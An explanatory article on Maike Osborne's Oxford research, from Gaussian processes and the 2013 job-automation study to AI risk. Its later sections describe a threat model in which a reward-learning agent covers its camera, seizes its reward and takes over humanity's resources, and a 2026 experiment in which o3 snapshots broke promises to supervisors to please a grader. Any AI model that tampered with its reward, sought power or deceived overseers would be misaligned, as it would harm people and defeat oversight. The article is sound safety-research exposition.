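# Maike (Michael) Osborne: machine learning research, public warnings about AI, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative

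## Osborne's machine learning research and career at Oxford

Maike Osborne is Professor of Machine Learning in the Department of Engineering Science at the University of Oxford. Until recently she published and testified as Michael Osborne, the name on most of her papers. According to ELLIS Oxford's *Maike Osborne*, she also directs a doctoral training centre in autonomous machines and co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a university research programme on how to govern AI. She co-founded Mind Foundry, a company that sells machine learning to defence customers.

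People outside her field mostly know her for a 2013 study with the economist Carl Benedikt Frey on which American jobs machines could do, and for her later warnings that advanced AI might endanger humanity. Both grew out of her engineering work. Her early algorithms monitored sensor networks, a job people used to do, and St Peter's College, Oxford, in *Our People*, still describes what she designs as "algorithms capable of substituting for human time and attention". Exeter College, Oxford, where she is a fellow, traces the jobs study to this interest in automation. Her concern with risk comes from another part of the same work. Her methods attach a measure of uncertainty to every estimate, and she finds no such measure in the way people now judge AI systems. "A system should know, and say, how much it does not know", Osborne writes in *Maike Osborne*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute,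 a non-profit that works on risks from AI.

### Bayesian inference and the Gaussian process

Bayesian inference starts with a stated degree of belief and uses the rules of probability to revise it as data arrive. Suppose an engineer puts the chance that a weather sensor is faulty at 2%, and the sensor then returns the same temperature ten times in a row. A faulty sensor would do this 90% of the time and a healthy one 1% of the time. Among 10,000 sensors, 200 would be faulty and 180 of those would show the pattern, as would 98 of the 9,800 healthy ones. The chance of a fault is now 180 in 278, or about 65%.

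The starting probability of 2% is the contested part. In her doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Gaussian Processes for Sequential Prediction, Optimisation and Quadrature* (2010), Osborne follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes in holding that any two reasoners with the same information should arrive at the same probability, so belief is subjective only because people know different things. This view is demanding because it assumes that the information determines the starting probability. In *Probabilistic Numerics and Uncertainty in Computations* (2015), Hennig, Osborne and Girolami acknowledge a continuing debate about how to choose and check such prior assumptions.

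Sensor readings trace out a curve, and for curves Osborne uses the Gaussian process, a probability model over unknown functions that gives, at every point, a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty. Roberts, Osborne and colleagues (2012), in *Gaussian Processes for Sequential Bayesian Inference*, build the idea up from just two points. Take the temperature at noon and at one o'clock, on a scale where 0 is the seasonal average. Before any reading, each has mean 0 and variance 1 (variance is the square of the typical error). One more number, the covariance, states how closely the two temperatures move together. Let it be 0.8. Now the noon reading comes in at 1. For one o'clock, the rules for bell-shaped probabilities give:

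new mean = 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

new variance = 1 − 0.8² = 0.36

The forecast has moved most of the way towards the reading, and the typical error has fallen from 1 to 0.6. If the covariance were only 0.1, as it might be between noon today and some time next week, the same reading would give a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.99, almost the same as the engineer's forecast before the reading. When the variance at a point stays near its starting value, the data carry almost no information about that point.

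A covariance function computes the covariances from the distance between points. The most common one, scaled to a variance of 1, is exp(−(d/λ)²), where d is the distance and λ is a length-scale that sets how quickly the curve varies. Points half a length-scale apart have a covariance of about 0.8, and points one and a half apart have about 0.1. With many readings, matrix algebra replaces the multiplication above, and computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings kept. In his thesis, Osborne therefore put a good deal of effort into updating the calculation as readings arrive and discarding the readings that add the least information.

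The formula for the variance does not include the value of the reading. An engineer can therefore calculate how much a measurement would reduce the uncertainty before taking it, and much of what Osborne built uses this property. The property is also a weakness, because as long as the covariance function stays fixed, a very surprising reading leaves the error bars as narrow as an expected one would. The stated uncertainty is therefore only as reliable as that function. The thesis deals with this by averaging over many candidate settings of the function instead of relying on one.

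Long-range forecasting is also difficult because a Gaussian process's predictions return towards the prior mean away from the data. Predicting a battery's remaining life means forecasting far beyond its past readings, and one early study had concluded that Gaussian processes lacked long-range predictive power for batteries. Richardson, Osborne and Howey (2017), in *Gaussian process regression for forecasting battery state of health*, added information that a single cell's past readings could not supply. They replaced the flat prior mean with formulas for how lithium-ion cells degrade, so the Gaussian process modelled only the departures from those formulas. They also pooled data from cells with similar histories.

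### Choosing what to measure next

In Osborne's thesis, each sensor reading used energy and, in covert work, could reveal the sensor's presence. An algorithm could wait until the variance exceeded some limit before taking another reading.

Bayesian optimisation extends this to the search for the best setting of something slow or expensive to test, such as a machine that needs a day for each trial. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process to the trials so far, calculates each untried setting's expected gain over the best result, tests the setting with the highest expected gain, and fits again. Suppose the best score so far is 0.75, and one untried setting has a predicted score of 0.8 with a typical error of 0.1, while another has a predicted score of 0.5 with a typical error of 0.6. The second is the better choice, with an expected gain of about 0.13 against 0.07, because its score could turn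 out to be far above 0.75 and a poor result would waste only a day.

Osborne did not invent this approach, and her thesis notes that its simplest version resembles a method from 1998. She and Roman Garnett developed the core theory together and extended the approach to planning several trials ahead, and she added a way to handle noisy results. The thesis reports that, in experiments Garnett ran, the approach significantly outperformed competing methods on a wide range of standard test problems.

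Averaging over many possible models, as the thesis does, means computing an integral (the area under a curve), usually one with no exact formula. The standard Monte Carlo approach evaluates the curve at random points and averages the results. Bayesian quadrature, which the thesis takes from 1991 work by the statistician Anthony O'Hagan, fits a Gaussian process to the curve. The area under a Gaussian process has a bell-shaped distribution, so a handful of evaluations yields both an estimate of the area and a variance for it. Osborne added a way of choosing the evaluation points to shrink that variance, but choosing them well took time, whereas random points take almost none to generate. *Sampling for Inference in Probabilistic Models with Fast Bayesian Quadrature* (2014), which she co-wrote, presents a method that is meant to choose points fast enough to be worthwhile even when each evaluation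 is quick. It favours places where the curve is probably high or still poorly known.

All of this assumes that the past resembles the future. Changepoint detection handles cases where that assumption fails, such as when a sensor jams or starts to drift. For the most drastic breaks, the covariance function gives readings on opposite sides of the break a covariance of zero. In the two-point example, one o'clock would then keep its mean of 0 and variance of 1, regardless of the noon reading. When the time of the break is unknown, the algorithm weighs many candidate times by how well each explains the readings and returns a probability for each. According to the thesis, Garnett supplied most of the new covariance functions, described there as the bulk of the novelty, while Osborne supplied the quadrature used to weigh the candidate times and the theory for cases where the fault lies in the observations.

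### Algorithms that estimate their own error

Bayesian quadrature treats the answer to a calculation as an unknown to be inferred from the parts already done. Probabilistic numerics applies this view to numerical work in general, including optimisation and the solution of differential equations. Ordinary numerical routines also estimate their errors, but Hennig and colleagues point out that these estimates are informal checks, used mostly to decide when a program should stop, and that the next program in a chain cannot use them as probabilities. They trace the probabilistic approach back to Poincaré in the nineteenth century. Hennig, Osborne and Hans Kersting published a textbook on the field, *Probabilistic Numerics*, in 2022.

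The 2015 paper uses the trapezoid rule as an example, the school method of joining points on a curve with straight lines and adding up the area underneath. The rule gives exactly the Bayesian quadrature estimate of someone who expects the curve to be rough and full of kinks. In a test on a smooth curve, exp(−sin²(3x) − x²), the estimate converged, but its stated error did not shrink in step with the real error. With a prior that favours smooth curves, the estimate converged much faster and its stated error tracked the real error better.

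Then they switched to a curve that really was rough. The trapezoid rule was now the best available method, and its error estimates were calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. The smooth prior was strongly over-confident. An algorithm's estimate of its own error can thus be badly wrong without any sign of this in its output. Using the data to choose among priors helps but takes more computing, and the paper leaves open how far that extra computing can be reduced.

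### Telling a planet from a starspot

In *Maike Osborne*, Oxford's Department of Engineering Science lists uses of her methods in fields as different as finance and the study of pigeon navigation. The search for planets around other stars is a good example of what these methods add, because a false signal can look exactly like a discovery.

An orbiting planet tugs its star back and forth, so astronomers look for a regular pattern in the star's speed towards or away from Earth. Dark spots on a rotating star can also produce such a pattern. In 2012 a team led by Xavier Dumusque announced a planet of about Earth's mass orbiting Alpha Centauri B, the nearest Sun-like star, every 3.24 days. The planet's signal was half a metre per second, and the team had to remove signals about twenty times as large, caused by the star's own activity, to detect it.

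Rajpaul, Aigrain and colleagues (2015), in *A Gaussian process framework for modelling stellar activity signals in radial velocity*, a group that included Osborne and Roberts, brought in other evidence from the same starlight. Spots and the magnetic regions around them also change the star's calcium emission and distort the shape of its spectral lines. A planet does neither. So the group modelled three series of measurements together, each as a mixture of one hidden Gaussian process G, which stands for the star's activity, and its rate of change G′:

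speed = a·G + b·G′

calcium emission = c·G

line distortion = d·G + e·G′

Each series has its own noise. A periodic signal from the star's activity should leave traces in the other series, while one that appears only in the star's speed points to a planet.

So flexible a model could mistake the signals of real planets for those of starspots, so the group tested it on simulated data containing artificial planets. The hardest to detect had the same period as the star's rotation and a signal of 0.28 metres per second, about a sixth of the spots' signal. The method estimated the planet's signal at 0.33 metres per second, give or take 0.05. The group then studied Gliese 15 A, a star whose reported planet has a period of 11.44 days, awkwardly close to a quarter of the star's 44-day rotation. The model fitted the data far better with the planet than without it, supporting the planet's existence.

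The model explained the significant variation in Alpha Centauri B's speed by stellar activity alone, without a planet. It used 14 adjustable numbers for all three series, where the original planet-free model had used 23 for the speeds. When the group added a planet with a 3.24-day orbit, the best fit gave it almost no pull on the star. They did not claim to have proved that the planet was absent, and they had not yet explained why the earlier analysis had found one. *Ghost in the time series* (2015), a follow-up led by Rajpaul, concluded that the signal almost certainly came from the dates on which astronomers had observed the star. The original method made the same "detection" in synthetic data with the same dates and no planet. Subtracting the star's activity had also suppressed other patterns caused by the observing schedule, leaving one that looked like a planet.

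### The doctoral centre, the employment programme and Mind Foundry

Osborne submitted her thesis at New College, Oxford, in 2010, as part of a project funded jointly by the arms company BAE Systems and Britain's engineering research council. Stephen Roberts, who co-wrote nearly all the papers behind the thesis, later won government money for a doctoral training centre in Autonomous Intelligent Machines and Systems (AIMS CDT) and, according to Somerville College, became its first director. AIMS CDT's *Annual Review 2019* names Osborne as director. The centre trains doctoral students in machine learning, robotics, sensor systems and verification (methods for showing that a system does what its designers intended). AIMS CDT's *Industry studentships* advertises a joint place with AIGI for October 2027, under Osborne and AIGI's other co-director, Robert Trager.

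Osborne moved into policy after the jobs study. In January 2015 she joined the Oxford Martin School, an institute within the university, as lead researcher on its Programme on Technology and Employment, according to the school's *Professor Maike Osborne*.

A year later she and Roberts commercialised their algorithms through a spinout, Mind Foundry. Oxford University Innovation's *Machine learning spinout from Oxford University unlocks big data insights* (2016) reported that the company had £1.2 million from private investors, a university fund and the investment company Oxford Sciences Innovation. Mind Foundry later raised another $13.6 million, at a time when it was pitching its platform to insurers. In 2023 it opened a research laboratory in Oxford with the Japanese insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa, with both founders on the advisory board, according to the University of Oxford (2023). The company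 has since shifted its emphasis towards defence. Mind Foundry's *Machine Learning for Defence & National Security* describes one product that combines data from many sensors into a single picture of a battlefield, a problem close to that of Osborne's thesis, and another that helps analysts rank possible threats.

Mind Foundry's *Leadership Team* lists Osborne as co-founder and Chief Science Officer, and Endole's *Mind Foundry Limited*, which republishes company-register data, lists her as a director. She therefore has a commercial interest in how buyers and governments judge AI. Her company advertises models that "assess and relay their certainty". She publicly argues for calibrated, auditable claims about AI systems, and says in the University of Oxford's *Meeting the needs of society with AI* that democratic societies, not only "large, opaque tech firms", should steer the technology. Rules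 reflecting these views could well favour a small supplier that promotes its models as transparent and able to state their uncertainty.

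## The 2013 forecast of which jobs could be automated, and how it has held up

Frey and Osborne estimated in *The Future of Employment* (2013) that 47% of Americans worked in occupations that machines might be able to take over within a decade or two. According to a case study in the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, the two later worked with the BBC on a web tool, "Will a robot take your job?", where people could look up their occupation. Other researchers applied the probabilities for American occupations to other countries' workforces. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, who became the best-known critics of the method, cite results of 35% for Finland and 59% for Germany in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016).

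Economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, which a programmer can write down as rules. In 2004 two of them, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, wrote that it was hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. In 2010 Google announced that it had self-driving cars. Frey and Osborne concluded that machines could learn almost any task from enough data, routine or not, unless a specific engineering problem stood in the way. Their method was to look for those problems in each occupation.

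### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne started with O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes each occupation by its tasks and by standard scores for the skills and abilities it needs. After merging some categories to match the employment statistics and dropping those without data, they were left with 702 occupations, covering 97% of American jobs.

Drawing on a workshop in Osborne's department, they and a group of machine learning researchers then read the task descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 or 0. A 1 meant state-of-the-art equipment could do every task in the job, given enough data to learn from. They chose the 70 they felt surest about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers and waiters got a 0.

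To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne needed features that all occupations share. They picked nine O*NET scores to stand for three "bottlenecks", the kinds of work they thought would be hardest to automate.

| Bottleneck | Why machines struggled in 2013 | O*NET scores |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Robots could not reliably identify and handle irregular objects in cluttered places | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces |
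| Creative intelligence | Programs could easily produce novelty, but nobody could state precisely what makes a new thing valuable | Originality; fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Programs could barely recognise emotion in real time and lacked common sense | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

The scores come with concrete examples. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low and open-heart surgery is high.

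A Gaussian process did the rest, linking occupations with similar scores much as Osborne's earlier models linked sensor readings close together in time. The unknown function f is a hidden "automatability", and a standard formula turns it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−f))

An f of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, 0.85 gives 70% and 3.9 gives 98%. For an occupation unlike any of the 70, the probability moves towards 50%, the starting assumption.

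To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labels, had it predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen automatable occupation above a randomly chosen non-automatable one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The Gaussian process reached 0.894, against 0.827 for ordinary logistic regression, in which raising a given score can only move the probability in one direction. So the classifier could predict the researchers' opinions well from the nine scores. The test did not show whether those opinions were right, and nobody could check that before the automation had happened.

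The classifier used for the final estimates allowed for errors in the labels, so its estimates could contradict them. For six of the 70 labelled occupations, the estimated probability of automation fell on the opposite side of 50% from the label. Waiters were labelled 0 (not automatable) but received an estimate of 94%, while surveyors were labelled 1 (automatable) but received 38%.

Frey and Osborne classed occupations as "high risk" if their probability of automation was above 70%. These occupations employed 47% of American workers, about 65 million people. Another 19% worked in occupations between 30% and 70%, and 33% in occupations below 30%.

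Fashion models have an estimated 98% probability of automation, the same as bank tellers and just below telemarketers, who top the list at 99%. The classifier used only nine scores for each job, and none of them measures whether customers want to see clothes on a real person. Modelling presumably needs little negotiation, originality or care for others, so its scores look much like those of clerical work.

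### What the 47% means

The 47% is an estimate of technical feasibility and does not imply 47% unemployment. Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". Employers may keep workers who cost less than machines, and regulation or public resistance can slow adoption. The study also left out new jobs that the technology might create. An occupation counted only if machines could do all of it, so the estimate does not identify jobs that machines change without taking over.

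Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, went further, writing that the study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. This is too generous to the original, which gave readers some reason to take it as a prediction. In 2013 they said they expected that the high-risk jobs could be automated "relatively soon". They also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with most transport, office and factory work automated in a first wave and creative and social work much later.

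They defend the size of the number more convincingly. In 1900 more than 40% of American workers were in agriculture, and now fewer than 2% are. They argue that someone estimating in 1900 how many jobs were exposed to new technology would probably have arrived at a similar figure.

### Whole occupations or individual workers

Arntz and colleagues object that machines take over tasks, and people with the same job title often do different tasks. Even a high-risk occupation usually includes some work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face. Their study used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which workers report what they do in their jobs. They estimated how workers' answers relate to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, then calculated a probability of automation for each worker. By this method, an average of 9% of jobs across 21 countries were automatable, ranging from 6% in Korea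 to 12% in Austria, with 9% in the United States.

A hypothetical example shows why the two methods can disagree so widely. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people and has a 75% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne's method counts all 100 as at risk because 75% is above the 70% threshold. The other method scores each worker separately. Twelve do only paperwork and score 90%, while the other 88 also deal with customers and score 60%. Only the 12 are above the threshold, so the count drops from 100 to 12. Most of that drop comes from using a threshold, since the average probability falls only from 75% to 64%.

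Osborne and Frey doubt that tasks vary enough to explain the gap. They argue that cashiers and taxi drivers do much the same work everywhere, and that where work does vary, firms simplify it so that machines can do it. Farm labourers' jobs in 1900 varied somewhat with soil and weather, yet the tractor eventually affected nearly all of them in developed countries. Osborne and Frey also object that Arntz and colleagues based the 9% estimate on workers' sex, age, education and income as well as their tasks. By that method, an accountant who earns more is harder to replace, and a female taxi driver with a PhD is less likely to lose her job to self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades.

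*Automation, skills use and training* (2018), an OECD study by Nedelkoska and Quintini, avoided that problem by leaving out the demographic variables, and it used finer occupational groups. It estimated that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had a probability of automation above 70%. That amounted to more than 66 million workers, according to IZA World of Labor's *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported* (2018). Osborne and Frey replied that Nedelkoska and Quintini had not published the data needed to show that differences between workers in the same occupation produced the lower figure. Osborne and Frey added that two or three occupations might account for the whole result, and that the median job still had a 48% probability of automation.

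The OECD study estimated that another 32% of jobs had a probability of automation between 50% and 70%, so a 50% threshold would raise its figure from 14% to 46%. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, calculate that the same threshold would give 64% with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The OECD estimate would still be lower, but by 18 percentage points instead of the 33 between the published figures of 14% and 47%.

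As evidence that tasks vary, Arntz and colleagues cite work by David Autor and Michael Handel, which found very large differences in the tasks of people in the same occupation. But Coelli and Borland, who otherwise criticize Frey and Osborne harshly, doubt that such differences explain the 9%. They attribute most of the gap between the 9% and the 47% to the survey data, which sort workers into only 39 broad occupational groups and so blur the contrast between risky and safe occupations in the same group. The 9% is therefore a poor correction of the 47%.

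### The trouble with the labels

Both lower estimates depend on the 70 labels from Oxford, so a mistake in the labels affects all three figures. Coelli and Borland think the labels are the weakest part of the method. Of the 70 occupations, 37 were labelled automatable, including the occupation "accountants and auditors". O*NET lists 17 tasks for it, including interviewing workers to check that they comply with the law, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to management. Coelli and Borland find it hard to see how a group of experts could have agreed that machines could do all 17.

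They also criticise the question put to the researchers, who had to assume that the data were available, although collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs. Thirteen professional and technical occupations got a 1, and twelve of these are average or above for gathering information. Frey and Osborne did not explain how they combined the experts' opinions, and Coelli and Borland suspect that technologists tend to overrate technology.

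Frey and Osborne took some precautions against labelling errors. They labelled only the occupations they were confident about, let the classifier correct those labels, and found that it predicted well whichever half of them it was trained on. In 2018 they cited waiters as a success for the classifier. The experts had judged the job safe from automation, but the classifier predicted otherwise, and in 2016 a restaurant chain called Eatsa opened with no waiters. One chain is weak evidence, since a restaurant designed to do without waiters does not need a machine that can do everything a waiter does. The precautions could catch a label that was out of line with similar occupations, but if the researchers were too optimistic about automating clerical and financial work in general, the classifier would have learned the same bias.

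In theory, dexterity protects a job from automation, but occupations in the high-risk group average 36 for manual dexterity, compared with 22 in the low-risk group. Coelli and Borland take this as a sign that the estimates contradict the theory behind them. The contradiction comes partly from comparing averages, because jobs that need skilled hands tend to need less negotiation or originality. When Coelli and Borland put all nine scores into a single regression, manual dexterity and cramped work made a label of 1 less likely, consistent with the theory, but finger dexterity and negotiation made it more likely.

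The 70% line is also arbitrary. The researchers labelled drivers of light trucks and delivery vans as automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of 69%, so they are not in the 47% of jobs counted as at risk. Raising the line to 90% cuts that share to 31%. Few occupations have middling probabilities, and Frey and Osborne took this as a sign that a first wave of automation would give way to a plateau. Coelli and Borland think the pattern is more likely an artefact of fitting the classifier to an almost even split of ones and zeros. Osborne and Frey reply that the classifier's confidence is well founded because it correctly predicted most of the labels hidden from it. This is a reason to trust it over a rival model trained on the same labels, but it does not show that the labels are right.

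### What happened to employment after 2013

Coelli and Borland also compared the probabilities with changes in American employment between 2013 and 2018. They accepted that Frey and Osborne had not forecast job losses, and tested only whether occupations with high probabilities had grown more slowly than the rest. Employment grew by about 7% in the high-risk group and 11% elsewhere, a difference that could be due to chance. Using the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, they estimated that growth was 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 100% than at 0%, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

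The old distinction between routine and non-routine work, which Frey and Osborne had called inadequate for the new technology, accounted for much of this. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1%, while the other broad groups grew by 11% or 12%. After Coelli and Borland controlled for these groups, the effect of the probabilities shrank to 2.7 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The classifier gave personal care aides a 74% probability of automation, but their number nearly doubled to more than two million.

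The forecast covered "a decade or two", or until about 2033, so five years is a short test. The result still shows that the probabilities were of little use for predicting which occupations would shrink first. Policymakers who used them for this had a simpler and better guide available.

### The reappraisal after generative AI

In 2013 Frey and Osborne argued that machines lacked social intelligence even in text conversations, citing the failure of chat programs to pass for human in the annual Loebner Prize contest. Large language models such as GPT-4 undermined that argument. Frey and Osborne revisited their forecast in *Generative AI and the future of work*, which a journal accepted in August 2023 and published in February 2024.

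They concluded that the social bottleneck had weakened wherever people deal with each other through a screen. In *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, Frey (2023) gave the rule of thumb that a machine can potentially do any task someone can do remotely, and that more transactional relationships are more exposed. Frey expected long-standing relationships that benefit from meeting in person to stay with humans. Meyer (2023) quotes the paper's short explanation, "LLMs don't have bodies", in *Generative AI is not yet an automation technology*.

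In the same announcement as Frey, Osborne said that in the physical world "we can't accept mistakes", and that neural networks whose decisions nobody can explain make plenty of them. She expected generative AI to stay for the time being in lower-stakes work such as customer service, or in warehouses, where engineers can simplify the surroundings. The announcement gives driving as an example of work where the stakes are too high. This was a marked change from 2013, when she and Frey had argued that truck driving would soon be automated and their classifier had put taxi drivers' probability of automation at 89%.

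They also expected creativity to remain a bottleneck to automation. They argued that AI does best when people know what they want to optimise, such as the score in a video game, and that someone who wants a wholly new kind of work has no such target. Frey told Meyer that the technology suited "sequels rather than breakthroughs".

Frey and Osborne argued that generative AI helps less skilled workers by supplying what they lack. It can turn a poor writer into an average one, so more people can do work that used to be closed to them. The added competition can push down wages for people already in the occupation, as happened to taxi drivers when Uber arrived. Frey and Osborne expected this effect to matter more in the near term than outright replacement, since a person still has to check a model's output for invented facts. For that reason, they declined to publish a new figure to replace the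 47%.

Frey and Osborne's later reasoning conflicts with their 2013 ranking. The jobs most exposed in 2013 were mostly low-paid, and many involved serving people in person: waiters and hotel desk clerks were given a 94% probability of automation, and shop assistants 92%. Writers were given 4%, as were developers of software applications, and mathematicians were given 5%. But people can write, program and do mathematics remotely, and a computer can often check a program or a proof, which gives an AI system the kind of target that Frey and Osborne said it needs. By their later tests, the figures for programmers and mathematicians look much too low. In the 2013 paper's discussion of technology, Frey and Osborne made a better forecast for programmers than their classifier did, writing that algorithms which learn to write code would probably come to outdo human programmers.

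## The 2022 argument about reward and the warning to Parliament in January 2023

In January 2023 Osborne and her doctoral student Michael Cohen warned a committee of MPs that advanced AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed millions of people but left the survivors able to rebuild would not be existential. Governments usually write safety rules in response to accidents. Nobody can do that after an extinction, so the case for a rule to prevent one has to rest on reasoning about machines that nobody has built yet.

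Cohen and Osborne had published such reasoning the year before, with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable AI system that learns from reward is likely to take control of the reward, with catastrophic consequences for people.

### The box, the camera and the sheet of paper

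Reward is the number that designers train a learning system to maximise. The system, or agent, acts, receives some reward, and comes to favour the actions that bring more. It has to choose between collecting reward and finding out where more of it might come from. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation, 2022), Cohen and Hutter trace this problem to 1933, when the pathologist William Thompson asked how to assign two untested treatments to a series of patients so that as many as possible would be cured. A doctor who sticks to one treatment may miss the better one, but each trial of the worse one may leave a patient uncured.

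Their example is a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. The designers point a camera at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera reads. Two models of the world explain the agent's past rewards. In the box model, reward equals the number on the box, and in the camera model, it equals the number that reaches the camera. The two numbers have always matched so far, so every reading has been equally probable under both models. Bayesian inference therefore leaves the odds between the models unchanged, even after a million readings.

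Holding a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera would show which model is correct. The agent would receive a reward of 1 whatever number the box displayed, which would refute the box model. The test could not favor the box model, because all the agent's evidence about reward comes through the camera.

Whether the agent should run this test depends on the cost. Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the test takes one step, and the agent has 1,000 steps left afterwards. The test costs at most 0.6, the reward for the step it takes up. If the camera model is right, the agent can leave the paper in place and collect 1 at every step instead of 0.6. At even odds between the models:

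expected gain = 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) × 1,000 = 200

Osborne's earlier algorithms used much the same reasoning to choose which settings to try. Here the test would be worthwhile even if the agent gave the camera model a probability of only 1 in 500, because the expected gain would still be 0.8.

### From the test to a catastrophe

Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions to get from the sheet of paper to a catastrophe:

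1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as people do. People came up with the camera model, so the agent would too.
2. The agent understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera model. With the numbers above, the bias would have to push that model's probability below about 1 in 670 to make the test a bad bet.
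4. The test is cheap whichever model is true.
5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably achieve anything that no conceivable theoretical argument rules out. Lasting control of its own reward is one such achievement.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win. In this case the weaker side is humanity.

Whether the assumption about bias holds depends heavily on what the agent does. A program that has only ever seen chess positions might never consider a computer that stores the results of chess games, because a world made of one chessboard is much simpler than a world containing that computer. An agent that runs a business needs a model of the physical world anyway, and that world includes its own camera.

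Covering the lens would be harmless if the agent stopped there. But its reward cannot go above 1, so it can increase the expected total only by making sure the camera keeps reading 1. More energy always helps with this, whether the threat is an asteroid, a cosmic ray or a person who wants to remove the paper. In the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent glues a photograph of a smiling person over its camera and might then eliminate anyone who could take it down. Cohen adds there that the agent could always put more energy into protecting its sensors, and always would, eventually leaving people with none for growing food.

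The conclusion depends on all six assumptions. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be about 53%. At 70% each, it would be about 12%. The argument is therefore a reason to take the danger seriously, even if the assumptions are too uncertain to make the danger likely. An agent that doesn't fit one of the assumptions could still be dangerous in some other way.

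Designers can also try to break an assumption on purpose. The simplest way is myopia. An agent that counts only the reward for the next step would compare an expected gain of 0.2 with a cost of up to 0.6 and leave the lens alone. It would also be of little use for a project that takes months. Cohen and colleagues discuss four other approaches and have concerns about each of them:

- imitation learning, in which a system copies what people do;
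- quantilization, which picks at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best;
- risk aversion;
- inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour.

The last of these does not obviously escape the original problem, because evidence about people's behaviour also reaches the agent through sensors.

### Whether trained systems aim at reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, doubts that training by reward produces agents whose main aim is reward. He allows that they may care about it somewhat, but expects other aims to matter more. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) describes reward as something that shapes a system's habits during training. If an engineer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever was going on inside the robot at the time, mostly recognising rubbish and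 picking it up. If the robot later learns that the button exists, none of those habits leads it to seize the button. Turner points out that if the room happened to have blue walls, they would have accompanied every reward too, and nobody expects the robot to pursue blue walls. Similarly, evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced people who mostly care about other things.

Much of the disagreement is about which systems the argument describes. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised planner that works out how its actions affect reward and chooses those that earn the most. AIXI, the theoretical design Hutter is known for, is a planner of this kind. Turner agrees that AIXI would kill everyone and seize its reward, but he doubts that real training produces anything close to it. His essay deals mainly with common methods that adjust a network's behaviour directly, without building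 a planner that looks for reward.

Cohen replied that some tasks require an agent to pursue reward deliberately. If an agent has fifty attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games, it can do well only by working out what raises the score and doing it. A system that was good at this in general would have a habit of tracing reward to its source, and Cohen expects it to apply that habit elsewhere. This is a good reason to expect a capable system to pursue reward in some settings, which Turner allows in his essay. It does not show that reward would be the system's main aim, and it gives even less reason to expect the system to tamper with its reward, since people who learn a new game by watching the score seldom open the console to change it.

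Turner acknowledged that his essay also left a gap about language models. These models are trained on enormous amounts of text before training by reward begins, so they already have the concept of reward, and training by reward could strengthen plans that involve it. He later accepted that this made reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, but still predicted that ordinary training would not produce a system that cares mainly about the reward signal.

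*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how far language models follow what they believe a grader rewards. The team, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to choose, in a coding task, between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

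| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The documents described only what the grader and the leaders wanted, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no example to imitate. The result counts against Turner's expectation that reward would be a relatively weak motive, at least for language models without safety training. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking if its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, for whatever underlying reason. Their result is still far from the sheet-of-paper example, because a model that breaks a promise to please a grader has not taken control of the grader.

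The danger also depends on how far ahead a system plans. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes systems that aim for the return on a single action instead of the reward for a whole task, and suggests they may be less likely to seize power. In the box example, an agent at even odds needs more than three steps after the test to make up for what it loses by testing. Fighting people for control of the energy supply would take far longer to produce a net gain.

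### The evidence of 25 January 2023

Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in the committee's inquiry into the governance of AI, Cohen in the room and Osborne by video link. In the transcript, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023), it is Cohen who says that superhuman AI "could kill everyone". By superhuman he meant better than people at pretty much any task.

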